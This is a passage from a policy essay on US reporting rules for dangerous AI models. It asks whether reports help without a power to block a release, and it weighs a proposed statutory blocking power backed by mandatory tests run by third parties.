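The order asked for recommendations on regulating dangerous models, which gave opponents some reason to worry that reporting was the first step toward licensing. But those recommendations could not have created a licensing system by themselves, and a later attempt to impose one would have needed its own legal basis.

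### Whether reporting was useful without a power to stop models

Others criticized the system for doing too little. Larkspur could have reported that its model helped amateurs with biological weapons and then released it on schedule. Officials would have known about the danger, but the public would have been no safer from an attacker who used the model the next day.

Governments can reduce harm without controlling the model. Health agencies could have reviewed their vaccine stocks, and Homeland Security officials could have looked for weaknesses in how companies screen orders for dangerous DNA. Most of these measures take longer than eight weeks, but some would have been useful for later models too. The same warning could have helped officials decide which developers to call and what improvements to request.

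Reports could also have let the government use its other powers with less disruption. If officials had learned about a weakness before a release, they could have negotiated with the developer before customers began to depend on the model. The events of June 2026 give this argument only limited support. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the administration intervened only after the model was public. Early access did not prevent the dispute, and once officials were alarmed, they acted quickly without a compulsory report.

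The critics were mostly right about a threat from an American user. If Larkspur had refused to change its plans, none of the powers in the table would have given officials a dependable way to keep the model from that user. An export control letter might have done so as a side effect, but its legal basis would have been open to challenge.

Congress could give the government a power designed for this purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that officials should be able to block models that third-party assessments find to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the letter arrived, the company repeated that it supported such a power as part of a fair and transparent statutory process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting what the administration could do to it, but those protections would have helped its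 rivals just as much.

Giving officials the power to block a model would also have given its developer a reason to skip tests whose results might stop its release, because testing was optional under the 2023 order. A law that granted this power would therefore need to require the tests and let someone other than the developer run them.
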